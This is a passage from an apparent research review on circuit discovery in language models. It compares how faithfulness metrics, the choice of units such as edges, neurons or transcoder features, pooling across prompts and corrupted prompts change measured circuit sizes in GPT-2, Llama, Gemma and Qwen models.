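Most small circuits only have to reproduce a comparison between two answers. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.03, while a circuit gives them 0.02 and 0.001. The ratio is 20 to 1 in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the circuit is perfectly faithful on that metric. But the circuit gives most of the probability to other words, and the total variation distance between its output distribution and the model's is at least 0.609.

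Kervadec and colleagues argue that aggressive pruning can harm text generation. It often preserves the top token but flattens the rest of the distribution, and sampling from these distributions can lead to repetition loops. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports KL divergence alongside accuracy because accuracy alone does not show whether a circuit reproduces the full model's output.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a more direct comparison in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 with two training targets, the right answer to the task and the full model's distribution over the whole vocabulary. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

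| Task | Training target | Edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Right answer | 320 | 98.7% |
| Indirect object | Whole distribution | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python documentation | Right answer | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | Whole distribution | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Matching the whole distribution took 1.6 times as many edges on one task and twice as many on the other. These ratios are rough, because the circuits are not the smallest that reach a fixed level of faithfulness. But the increase is small compared with the gap between these circuits and the 30% of edges in *Sparse or Dense?*. One likely reason is that the edges outside the circuit carried values from a corrupted prompt instead of zeros.

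Other recent searches also combine interventions with a metric over the whole vocabulary. *MechRL* (2026) searches for edge circuits in GPT-2 small, and *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for sets of heads and MLP blocks in two Qwen3 models. Both measure faithfulness as

1 − KL(circuit) / KL(everything ablated),

where each KL divergence is measured from the full model's prediction.

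*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* accepts a set of components if keeping it removes at least 80% of the divergence caused by ablating everything. If that divergence is 5, an accepted set can still have a divergence of 1. When the full model is almost certain of one token, the accepted set can therefore give that token a probability as low as e^(−1), or 37%. Both searches replace ablated parts with values from corrupted prompts, so they measure how much of the contrast between prompts a circuit explains. They do not show how many edges an ordinary prediction needs.

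### Several sets of edges can each be enough

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the high density they found may reflect redundancy, where a sparse circuit is one of many routes to the same answer. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by searching for circuits repeatedly and penalising each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. They set all edges outside each circuit to zero and counted an answer as correct if the right name was more likely than the wrong one.

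Two circuits for the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 929 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Together, the circuits from these searches covered 7,382 edges, or 23% of the graph.

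These circuits are not independent, however. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or other parts of the network interfere when the first circuit is gone. Punzo and colleagues also found no strong backup for their animacy circuits.

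Chen and colleagues also reduced the indirect-object circuit to three edges, which chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The edges run from the token vector to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of a head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. The head's queries and keys receive no input, so it presumably attends about equally to every position. The circuit may therefore be choosing the name that occurs less often, since the wrong name appears twice. If so, it finds the right name by a different method from the full model.

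A model can have many sufficient circuits and still need most of its edges. For example, if ten edges each add 0.5 to the logit difference between two possible answers, the full model has a difference of 5. Any one edge is enough to rank the right answer first, so there are ten sufficient circuits with no edges in common. But the right answer has a probability of only 0.62 with one edge, compared with 0.993 in the full model. It takes six edges to bring the error below 0.05 and all ten to recover 95% of the logit difference.

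Chen and colleagues give a more general argument for why such circuits exist. A large graph has so many subsets of edges that, if the contributions approximately add up, some subsets with few edges in common will have nearly the same total. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between these totals do not change the answer. Because the argument depends on that margin, it better explains why many circuits can choose the same token than how they could all match its exact probability.

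A single small group of neurons can also contain redundancy. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, identified six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after "an". They set all other MLP neurons in the same six layers to zero, except four that matter for many kinds of prompt, and then removed members of the group on 100 prompts. Removing any one of the six left the mean KL divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing the two most useful raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

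### Causal tests on ordinary text

Shilov and colleagues also come closest to combining causal tests with a whole-distribution metric on ordinary text. They used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text to find groups of neurons that often matter together:

1. Score each MLP neuron at the last token position by |h × ∂log p/∂h|, where h is its activation and p is the probability of the model's top token. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
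2. Link neurons that appear together on more prompts than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network into groups and keep those with at most 128 neurons.
4. Test the groups on another ten million prompts. Removing a group has to change the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Removing all other MLP neurons in the same layers, apart from a few that matter on many prompts, must change it by no more than 0.2.

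Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the same few also had to change the distribution by at least 0.7. Without this requirement, a group could pass because its layers hardly mattered on that prompt.

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed these tests for one or more layers, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Some group passed for at least four layers at once on 8.7% of prompts, and for at least 12 layers on 3.3%. These successes cover only part of a prediction, because every attention head and all the other layers still work normally.

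The low coverage is consistent with dense computation, but Shilov and colleagues warn that small groups may explain more of the model's behaviour than their search found. The search can only find groups that recur across prompts, so it misses small sets of neurons that matter only for a single sentence. It also excludes mechanisms that work across several token positions.

Kervadec and colleagues decided against activation patching because ordinary text has no natural corrupted version, and because testing millions of edges in large models would take too much computation. Scores like those of Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems, since they need no second prompt and come from one forward and one backward pass. Saturation would still affect them, and testing every subgraph would still be slow. Kervadec and colleagues estimate that evaluating their subgraphs of a 13-billion-parameter model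 on 5,000 inputs takes 66 days on one GPU. No published work appears to have ranked a language model's edges by estimated causal effect on ordinary text and then measured the error in the whole predicted distribution at each subgraph size.

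## How the choice of units changes the measured concentration

Researchers have to decide what counts as one unit before ranking contributions, and this choice can make the same computation look concentrated or spread out. Kervadec and colleagues gave every token position its own edges, while most circuit searches on GPT-2 small used one set of edges for the whole prompt, so the two sets of percentages refer to different graphs.

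Suppose three attention heads contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a logit. The strongest head, one of three units (33%), contributes 60% of the total. Splitting each head into a separate node for each of ten token positions makes 30 units. If each head reads from only one position, one unit of 30 (3%) still contributes 60%. If each head reads evenly from all ten positions, the strongest head becomes ten units of 0.6 each, so 60% of the total takes ten units of 30 (33%).

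| Units | Number of units | Units that hold 60% | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3 | 1 (33%) | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Heads at positions, each reading one position | 30 | 1 (3%) | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Heads at positions, each reading all ten evenly | 30 | 10 (33%) | 0.33 | 24.5 |

Splitting units raises the measured concentration only if the pieces are unequal, and it can also lower it. If three heads contribute 6, 3 and 1, the top head holds 60% of the total. The head that contributes 3 might get +5 from one position and −2 from another, while the other two heads read one position each. Splitting the heads by position keeps the +5 and −2 from cancelling, so the absolute scores become 6, 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 14, and the top unit's share falls to 43%.

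### Whole heads and MLP blocks

The coarsest graphs in common use have whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. For GPT-2 small, this graph has 32,491 edges, and published circuits include anywhere from 0.2% to about half of them, depending on the task and the faithfulness target.

A small share of the edges can still involve most of the components. A circuit of 812 edges, or 2.5% of the graph, has about five edges for each of the 157 sources, enough to include them all. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compares circuits at several levels of detail. Its method trains masks on nodes instead of edges. Each layer of GPT-2 small has two masks for its blocks, 12 for its heads, 768 for the individual numbers inside the attention block, 3,072 for the MLP neurons and 768 for the numbers in the MLP block's output. That makes 55,464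 masks, one fewer than the paper reports. Training works much as in Edge Pruning, and switching off a block also switches off everything inside it.

The table compares their circuits with those from Edge Pruning on three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model has to follow "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" instead of "she".

| Task | Method | Heads kept | MLP blocks kept | MLP neurons kept | KL divergence from full model |
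|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Edge Pruning | 57% | 100% | 100% | 0.169 |
| Indirect object | Node pruning | 24% | 50% | 26% | 0.466 |
| Pronoun | Edge Pruning | 28% | 100% | 100% | 0.070 |
| Pronoun | Node pruning | 22% | 25% | 9% | 0.337 |
| Year span | Edge Pruning | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0.044 |
| Year span | Node pruning | 6% | 50% | 9% | 0.048 |

The comparison is fairest on the year-span task, where both circuits are about equally close to the full model. Node pruning kept nine heads and about 3,350 neurons, while Edge Pruning kept 36 heads and all 36,864 neurons. On the other two tasks, the node-pruned circuits were smaller but diverged from the full model about three to five times as much as the edge-pruned ones.

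The 100% figures for Edge Pruning partly result from the way Haider and colleagues convert edges into nodes. Edge Pruning has no masks for neurons, so all 3,072 neurons in an MLP block count as kept unless pruning has removed the block's edges. A search over whole blocks cannot find unnecessary neurons inside them, so the circuit may not need every neuron.

Some of the neuron pruning comes from removing whole MLP blocks. In the year-span circuit, removing half of the blocks removes half of the neurons, and the remaining blocks keep 18% of theirs. A researcher could therefore describe the MLP part of this circuit as 50% of the blocks, 9% of all MLP neurons or 18% of the neurons in the remaining blocks.

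### A separate node at every token position

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* gives each token position its own copy of every head and MLP block. A year-span prompt has 12 tokens, so its graph has 12 × 32,491 edges within positions. It also has 432 × 78 attention edges, one for each combination of 432 head inputs and 78 pairs of positions, including each position paired with itself. The total is 423,588. For the longer indirect-object prompts, the paper reports an average of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

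Summing scores over positions can hide important edges, just as averaging over prompts can. Scores with opposite signs cancel, and an edge that scores 2 at one position ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, even though the first has the larger score at a single position.

To measure cancellation between positions on the indirect-object task, the researchers ranked GPT-2 small's edges twice, taking absolute values before summing over positions in one ranking and after summing in the other. The two rankings differed on 17% of the top 1% of edges, or about 55 of 325. Rankings made with a single method on different subsets of the prompts differed on only 4%. A separate comparison for edges with small effects at many positions gave almost the same figures.

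On the year-span task, position-aware circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted. A circuit that ignores position must include an edge at all 12 positions or at none, so an edge that matters at only one position adds 11 unnecessary copies. These copies account for a factor of up to 12 in the number of edges within positions, and better rankings probably explain some of the rest.

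The percentage of edges also depends on the denominator. A thousand position-specific edges are 0.24% of the 423,588 edges in the year-span graph. If each corresponds to a different edge in the position-free graph, they are 3.1% of its 32,491 edges.

Prompts of different lengths need a unit larger than a single position but smaller than the whole prompt. The researchers grouped tokens into spans with the same role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both fill the subject span. Including an edge between two spans includes every token-level edge between them. When a language model chose the spans without knowing which tokens mattered, it put all four digits of the start year into one span. Small circuits built on these spans were less faithful, and larger ones more faithful, than circuits built on spans that separated the century from the last two digits.

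### Single neurons

Neurons have a reputation as poor units, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies compared sparse features with the wrong numbers. Those studies used the outputs of MLP blocks instead of the neuron activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP block first computes 14,336 neuron activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce an output vector of 4,096 numbers.

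The difference can be large even when the computation is simple. Suppose one neuron is active and writes 0.5 to each of four output numbers. The computation uses one unit if we count activations and four if we count outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations give smaller circuits because the MLP's non-linear function acts on each one separately, which encourages the model to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. Nothing similar encourages the model to align them with individual output numbers.

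The experiment used verb agreement, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers", where "like" should be more probable than "likes". Units were scored on 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types. The circuits were then tested on 40 new pairs, with everything outside the circuit replaced by its mean value. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output numbers. About 100 neurons were enough to control which verb form the model chose. About 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the preference for the right verb.

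The scoring method affected the comparison between units. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse features. With relevance patching, which preserves the total attribution from layer to layer, this gap disappeared. Some of the apparent advantage of sparse features therefore came from errors in scoring the neurons.

Each neuron counts as a separate node at each token position, so a five-token prompt has about 2.3 million nodes, and 200 of them are 0.009% of the total. But the graph's nodes are only MLP neurons, and every attention head keeps working normally, so the 200 neurons are enough to reproduce only the MLP blocks' part in the behaviour.

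The edges between neurons were much less sparse within the chosen graph, which included only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and so had at most about 500,000 edges. The circuits passed 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. The paper describes this as 10% of the candidates, but it would be at least 20% of 500,000. The same edges are less than 0.00001% of the roughly 1.5 trillion possible connections between neurons in a five-token prompt. The percentages differ so much because the chosen graph already excludes nearly all the neurons.

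Even a relatively small set of neurons can also be too large to read through. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely tokens, except 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 257 scores add up to at least 128.5% of the total, so they cannot be separate shares of it. One likely reason is that the same contribution is counted again at neurons in successive layers.

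### Features that training makes sparse

Arora and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer, eight for each of the 4,096 numbers in Llama's vectors. For verb agreement, circuits made of these features were about as small as circuits made of neurons. Earlier work on the same benchmark used sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are sparse autoencoder features.

Edges in sparse feature circuits can mean something different from edges between heads. According to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, earlier work on sparse feature circuits first selects features by their scores and then scores connections between the selected features, even if those features have no direct connection in the model. That work also tests faithfulness only for nodes. Its edge counts therefore cannot be compared directly with the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

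Contributions look concentrated among features partly because training forces few features to be active. One type of transcoder, TopK, keeps only the k largest feature activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses both k and the total number of features. If k is 64 and the transcoder has about 32,000 features, at most 0.2% of them are active. With a million features and the same k, at most about 0.006% are. A share curve over all features would therefore reach 100% by these points on any prompt, however many features matter for the prediction.

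The number of active features is informative only alongside the size of the error they leave. Suppose an MLP block adds 10 to a logit, and five active features account for 7. An error term supplies the other 3, which might come from one neuron or from a thousand. Counting the error as one node gives a circuit of six nodes, but that node is a whole vector that could combine any number of causes. Leaving it out gives five nodes and loses 30% of the effect.

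Researchers treat error terms differently. In their neuron study, Arora and colleagues included an error term in a feature circuit if it scored above the threshold used for features. In the Matryoshka study, Arora and colleagues gave each error term its own learned score but treated it as an input, so the graph does not trace where the error came from. A circuit of 200 features and error terms can therefore leave more of the model unexplained than a circuit of 200 neurons, which has no error terms.

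Transcoders involve the same tradeoff, so attribution graphs need completeness scores. Cross-layer transcoders shrink the graph further by merging chains of similar features, but this doesn't change the operations the original model performs.

### When transcoder features are neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, none of them cross-layer, to find out what transcoders add to the neurons they imitate. A transcoder feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, and a strongly active neuron does much the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if both directions closely match those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

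Neuron features made up over half of all feature activations in late layers. In the last third of the layers, they were at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder except one, where they were about 38%. In early layers they were at most a third. Many of the nodes in the later layers of a transcoder graph are therefore effectively individual neurons.

Features and neurons do not match one for one. In a Gemma 3 4B transcoder with 262,000 features, the median matched neuron had two features, typically one for positive and one for negative activations. A matched feature fired about a third as often as its neuron. The rankings also differed. When a matched feature was the strongest at a token, its neuron had a median rank of 12 by activation. When it was the 32nd strongest, its neuron's median rank was about 250. Keeping only the top 50 neurons will therefore miss many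 of the neurons that match the 32 strongest features.

With the same number of active units, neurons do better than features on some tests and worse on others. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoders both at reproducing the MLP output and at preserving the model's predictions. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison selected neurons by the size of their activations instead of by their attribution scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski also selected neurons by activation and at first found that they did worse than transcoders. After they trained one matrix to correct the output of the selected neurons, the KL divergence from the original model was lower than with transcoders, but the MLP output was still less accurate.

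They conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce does not matter for the model's predictions. However, the trained matrix complicates the comparison because counts of active neurons leave out its effect on the output.

Results from attribution graphs were also mixed. With 10 to 100 active units per token, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A graph that keeps every neuron has a replacement score of 1 because it has no error terms, but it needs many more nodes than a graph of transcoder features, which leaves some of the computation unexplained.

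The features that do not match neurons are also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in the transcoder | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

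When the number of features increased about 32-fold, the number that both runs found only slightly more than doubled. The largest transcoder had 22,000 shared features, close to the 20,480 units in the layer when each neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. The other 98% of its features depend on the run, but they all count in the denominator when a researcher reports the fraction of features in a circuit.

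A transcoder's starting values also affect the kind of features it learns. When the researchers started the features at the directions of neurons, the share of features whose reading direction resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same training loss. Two transcoders can therefore imitate a block about equally well with different features, and attribution graphs built from them could have different share curves.

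A transcoder can also match an MLP block's output without matching its mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the derivatives of a Gemma transcoder with those of the MLP block it replaces. The similarity was about 0.3 both for all features together and for the neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for the other features. They tested only small changes to the input, so the other features might still capture how the block responds to larger changes. In a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to look less like any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not reflect the original model.

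Some evidence also suggests that features can be better units than neurons. For 1,500 two-word phrases, researchers picked the feature and the neuron that best indicated whether the phrase was present. On the text where each was most active, the feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the prompt activated three neurons in one layer, each of which also responds to unrelated things. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner unit for the colour. A circuit for this prompt could have one feature or three neurons as nodes at that point, and the single feature would be easier to interpret.

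### Counts, fractions and description lengths

A circuit's size can be measured by its number of units, the fraction of the graph they make up, or the length of the description that specifies them. The table gives all three for circuits from several studies. The last column gives the description length as the number of bits needed to list the units, log₂ C(N, k), for a circuit with k of the graph's N units. The neuron count for verb agreement assumes a five-token prompt.

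| Circuit | Units in graph | Units kept | Fraction | Bits to list them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, year span, GPT-2 small | 144 | 9 | 6.3% | 46 |
| Edges, indirect object, GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 1,100 | 3.4% | 6,900 |
| MLP neurons, year span, GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 3,350 | 9.1% | 16,200 |
| MLP neurons by position, verb agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,293,760 | 200 | 0.009% | 3,000 |

The circuits rank in the same order by count and by description length, with the nine heads smallest, but in a different order by fraction, with the Llama circuit smallest. None of these rankings shows which computation is most concentrated, because the circuits come from different models and tasks and reach different levels of faithfulness.

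A circuit's count is the number of items to inspect. Counts are comparable when the units are of the same kind and the studies treat positions and the rest of the model in the same way. The two neuron circuits differ in how they treat both. Haider and colleagues count a neuron once for the whole prompt, so 3,350 neurons on a 12-token prompt would be about 40,000 units if each position counted separately. They also prune attention heads, which the Llama study leaves intact. Units also differ in size. A head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights and an MLP neuron has 1,536, so a circuit of nine heads contains as many weights as one of 1,152 neurons.

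The fraction of a graph's units that a circuit contains is useful for comparing methods or faithfulness targets on that graph, but not for comparing graphs with different units. Using the same percentages for different graphs can also mislead. The MIB benchmark's smallest circuits contain 0.1% of the units, which is about 32 edges in GPT-2 small. In the neuron graph for a five-token prompt, 0.1% is about 2,300 neurons, over ten times as many as the 200 that gave almost perfect faithfulness. Testing neurons at MIB's percentages would therefore skip all the sizes at which the circuit begins to work.

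Description length can compare circuits with different units because it includes both the number of units and the number of alternatives to choose from. But it depends on which names the description may use. In the example with 30 units, listing the ten positions of the strongest head takes 24.8 bits, while naming the head takes 1.6 bits because there are three heads to choose from. The measure also leaves out the work of explaining what each unit does, so the 46 bits needed to list nine heads don't include an explanation of what each head computes.

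## Variation between tasks and inputs

Circuits for different tasks differ in size, even on the same graph. Two groups of researchers have applied one procedure to many tasks, which gives a fairer comparison than sizes taken from separate studies.

### Circuit sizes for different tasks

Hanna and colleagues (2025) compared circuits for different language tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they scored the edges between heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG on 500 examples, then kept the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reached 85% faithfulness. Averaged over the models, the circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the edges, and the circuit for answering questions about coloured objects contained 3.00%.

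Half of Hanna and colleagues' ten main tasks tested what they call formal competence, such as grammar and word meaning. The other half tested functional competence, such as reasoning, factual knowledge and keeping track of a situation. The table covers seven of the tasks. Hanna and colleagues describe the five circuits without a percentage as small or large.

| Task | Type | Example | What the corrupted prompt changes | Metric | Circuit size |
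|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | Formal | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | Whether the subject is plural | Probability difference | 0.71% |
| Gendered pronoun | Formal | "The heroine went home because" → "she" | The subject's gender | Logit difference | Small |
| Capital city | Functional | "France, whose capital," → "Paris" | The country | Logit difference | Small |
| Category | Formal | "Roses are a type of" → "flower" | The item | Probability difference | Large |
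| Indirect object | Functional | Naming the recipient of a gift | The giver's repeated name | Logit difference | Large |
| Entity tracking | Functional | "Box F contains the" → "apple" | The object in question | Logit difference | Large |
| Coloured objects | Functional | "What color is the textbook?" → "orange" | The colours and the object in question | Logit difference | 3.00% |

Both types of task include small and large circuits, so the formal tasks do not consistently use fewer edges. Circuit size corresponds more closely to whether the model must match up several items in the prompt. Three of the four tasks with large circuits require this, while in the three tasks with small circuits, the answer depends on a single noun or country. The exception is the category task, which has a large circuit even though its answer depends on one word. Seven tasks are too few to confirm this pattern.

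The metric also differs between tasks, and measuring probability differences can make a circuit look smaller. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a logit difference of 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. To reach 85% faithfulness, a circuit needs a logit difference of 2.8 if faithfulness is measured on logits, but only 1.64 if it is measured on probabilities, because the probability difference levels off near 1. Verb agreement might therefore need more than 0.71% of the edges if researchers measured it in logits. But the metric cannot explain the whole range, because the tasks scored on logits also include both small and large circuits.

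Part of every circuit's size has little to do with its task. Each circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, and most of the edges shared by every task ran between MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues report that the circuits shrank to half their size or less without this shared network. Removing the shared edges alone would shrink the coloured-objects circuit by less than a quarter, because the verb-agreement circuit contains all of them and is less than a quarter as large. The researchers may also have removed other edges attached to the shared MLP blocks.

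### How pooling prompts changes the count

Each of these sizes is for a circuit pooled over 500 prompts, which can be larger or smaller than the circuit that any single prompt needs.

Suppose each of three prompts depends on five equally important edges. All three share two of these edges, and each uses three more that the others do not. An edge scores 6 on a prompt that uses it and 0 on the others, so the average score is 6 for a shared edge and 2 for any other. If contributions add up, the number of edges in the circuit depends on how a researcher combines the prompts.

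| Rule | Edges kept |
|---|---|
| One prompt alone, at least 85% faithfulness | 5 |
| Every edge that any prompt uses | 11 |
| Three prompts together, at least 85% faithfulness on average | 9 |
| Edges with an average score of at least 3 | 2 |
| Edges that at least half of the prompts use | 2 |

The two-edge circuit accounts for only 40% of the effect on each prompt. No prompt uses more than five edges, but with 100 prompts of the same kind, the set of edges used by at least one prompt grows to 302, and reaching an average faithfulness of 85% takes 227 edges. The rules that keep only widely used edges still return two.

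How much the circuits of real prompts overlap depends on the units. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units by score as each prompt's circuit, and defined a task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of its 1,000 prompt circuits. With heads and MLP blocks as units and EAP-IG scores, the median share of a prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit was 88.6%. With single neurons it was 3.9%. Pooling prompts therefore changes little when the units are whole components, but it discards most of each prompt's circuit when they are neurons.

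The next table gives approximate sizes of the task circuits in Gemma 2 2B. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, divided into an easy part and a challenging part. In the colour-copying task, the model reads a passage about coloured objects and picks the right colour from labelled options.

| Task | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
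| ARC, challenging | 23 | 173 | 239 |
| ARC, easy | 23 | 460 | 522 |
| Addition | 24 | 851 | 937 |
| Indirect object | 22 | 1,824 | 910 |
| Boolean logic | 22 | 2,862 | 5,323 |
| Colour copying | 25 | 6,874 | 5,084 |

Component circuits are nearly the same size for every task, but under EAP-IG the largest neuron circuit is 40 times the smallest. Every prompt in every task started with about 24,000 neurons. The neuron counts measure how many neurons recur from prompt to prompt, not how many a prompt needs. Science questions vary a great deal in wording and subject, while the colour prompts probably resemble one another closely. Under EAP-IG, colour copying had the largest neuron circuit and challenging ARC questions the smallest in all five models. The order of the tasks in between depends on the scoring method. Relevance patching halves the indirect-object circuit and nearly doubles the one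 for Boolean logic.

A larger circuit of recurring neurons is not necessarily more important. In Gemma 2 2B, necessity, which compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set, was between 0.61 and 1.03 for addition, colour copying and both parts of ARC. It was close to zero for the indirect-object task and Boolean logic, although their circuits contained many more neurons than either ARC circuit. The Boolean result is unsurprising, because the model answered only 51% of those two-way questions correctly and so had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

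Prompts in a pool may also rely on different mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this by mixing two tasks. In one mixture, half of the prompts were additions and the other half asked which object was in a particular box. The researchers averaged EAP-IG scores over the mixture and kept the top 5% of edges in Llama 3.1 8B.

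| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box-question circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher could not have told from a faithfulness score that the mixed circuit combined two mechanisms.

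All three circuits had the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contained only 43% of the addition circuit. It was still just as faithful on additions, which suggests that additions needed fewer than 5% of the edges. Fixing circuit size therefore hides any growth from pooling the tasks. With a fixed faithfulness target, the mixture would probably have needed more edges than either task alone.

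### Task, template and corrupted prompt

A difference in circuit size between two tasks can also come from the wording of the prompts. Li and Subramani found an example when they repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. At least half of the indirect-object prompts shared 256 features, and setting them all to zero left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the prompt template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Counting recurring features on this task therefore mostly measures the template.

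Rai and colleagues varied the prompts while keeping the task the same. They built 32 versions of four tasks that differed in complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. For example, some indirect-object prompts had three people instead of two, and some used single letters instead of names. They found a separate circuit for each version, again with 5% of the edges, and tested it on related versions of the same task. Across three models they compared 136 pairs of versions:

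- In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version's prompts.
- In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did.
- In 7 pairs, neither did.

Rai and colleagues counted a failure only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise in their test sets. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Circuits also shared steadily fewer edges as the list positions got further apart. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of the edges found in either one, and circuits for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. The measured size of a circuit for this task can therefore depend on how many list positions the prompts cover. Sequence completion was much more uniform, and circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of versions.

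The corrupted prompts determine which parts of a computation can receive a nonzero score. In the colour-copying task, Li and Subramani's corrupted prompts change only the order of the answer options. The passage and question come before the options, so the model computes the same values for them on both prompts, and neurons at those positions score zero even if the answer depends on them. For addition, the corrupted prompt is a different sum, so neurons that read the numbers can score highly. The two circuits therefore cover different parts of the computation.

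The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the comparison between verb agreement and coloured objects. The corrupted prompts for verb agreement change only whether the subject is plural, while those for coloured objects change both the colours and the object being asked about. More edges carry different values for coloured objects, which could increase the circuit's size even if the underlying computation were no larger. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test several kinds of corrupted prompt on the same task.

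### Density on single inputs

Computation density is the area under the curve of reconstruction error against the fraction of edges kept. Each input has its own value, so the measure avoids both pooling and corrupted prompts. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec and colleagues found that density varied widely across their Wikipedia fragments. For some inputs a small subgraph reproduced the prediction almost perfectly, while others needed nearly the whole graph. One input with a density of 0.8 ended in "dates back to the 17th century. Then", which leaves many possible next words.

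Inputs that were dense in one model tended to be dense in others. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across the 13 models. Kervadec and colleagues take this as evidence that density depends partly on the text itself. But some of the agreement could come from differences in length among the fragments, which were the same for every model, or from the search finding poor subgraphs for the same kinds of input in every model.

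Uncertainty about the next token explains little of the variation in density. The correlation between density and the entropy of the predicted distribution was positive in every model but only between 0.06 and 0.28, so entropy linearly accounts for at most about 8% of the variance in density.

Kervadec and colleagues then looked at two properties of the words a model generates, their frequency in English and their position in the text:

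1. Give five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 660 short prompts from fiction, news and Wikipedia, and let each model write 30 more tokens.
2. Compute the density for every generated token. If a word consists of several tokens, use the highest value among them.
3. Train a regression model based on decision trees to predict a word's density from its frequency and position.
4. Use SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs to the regression, to estimate how much frequency and position raise or lower density.

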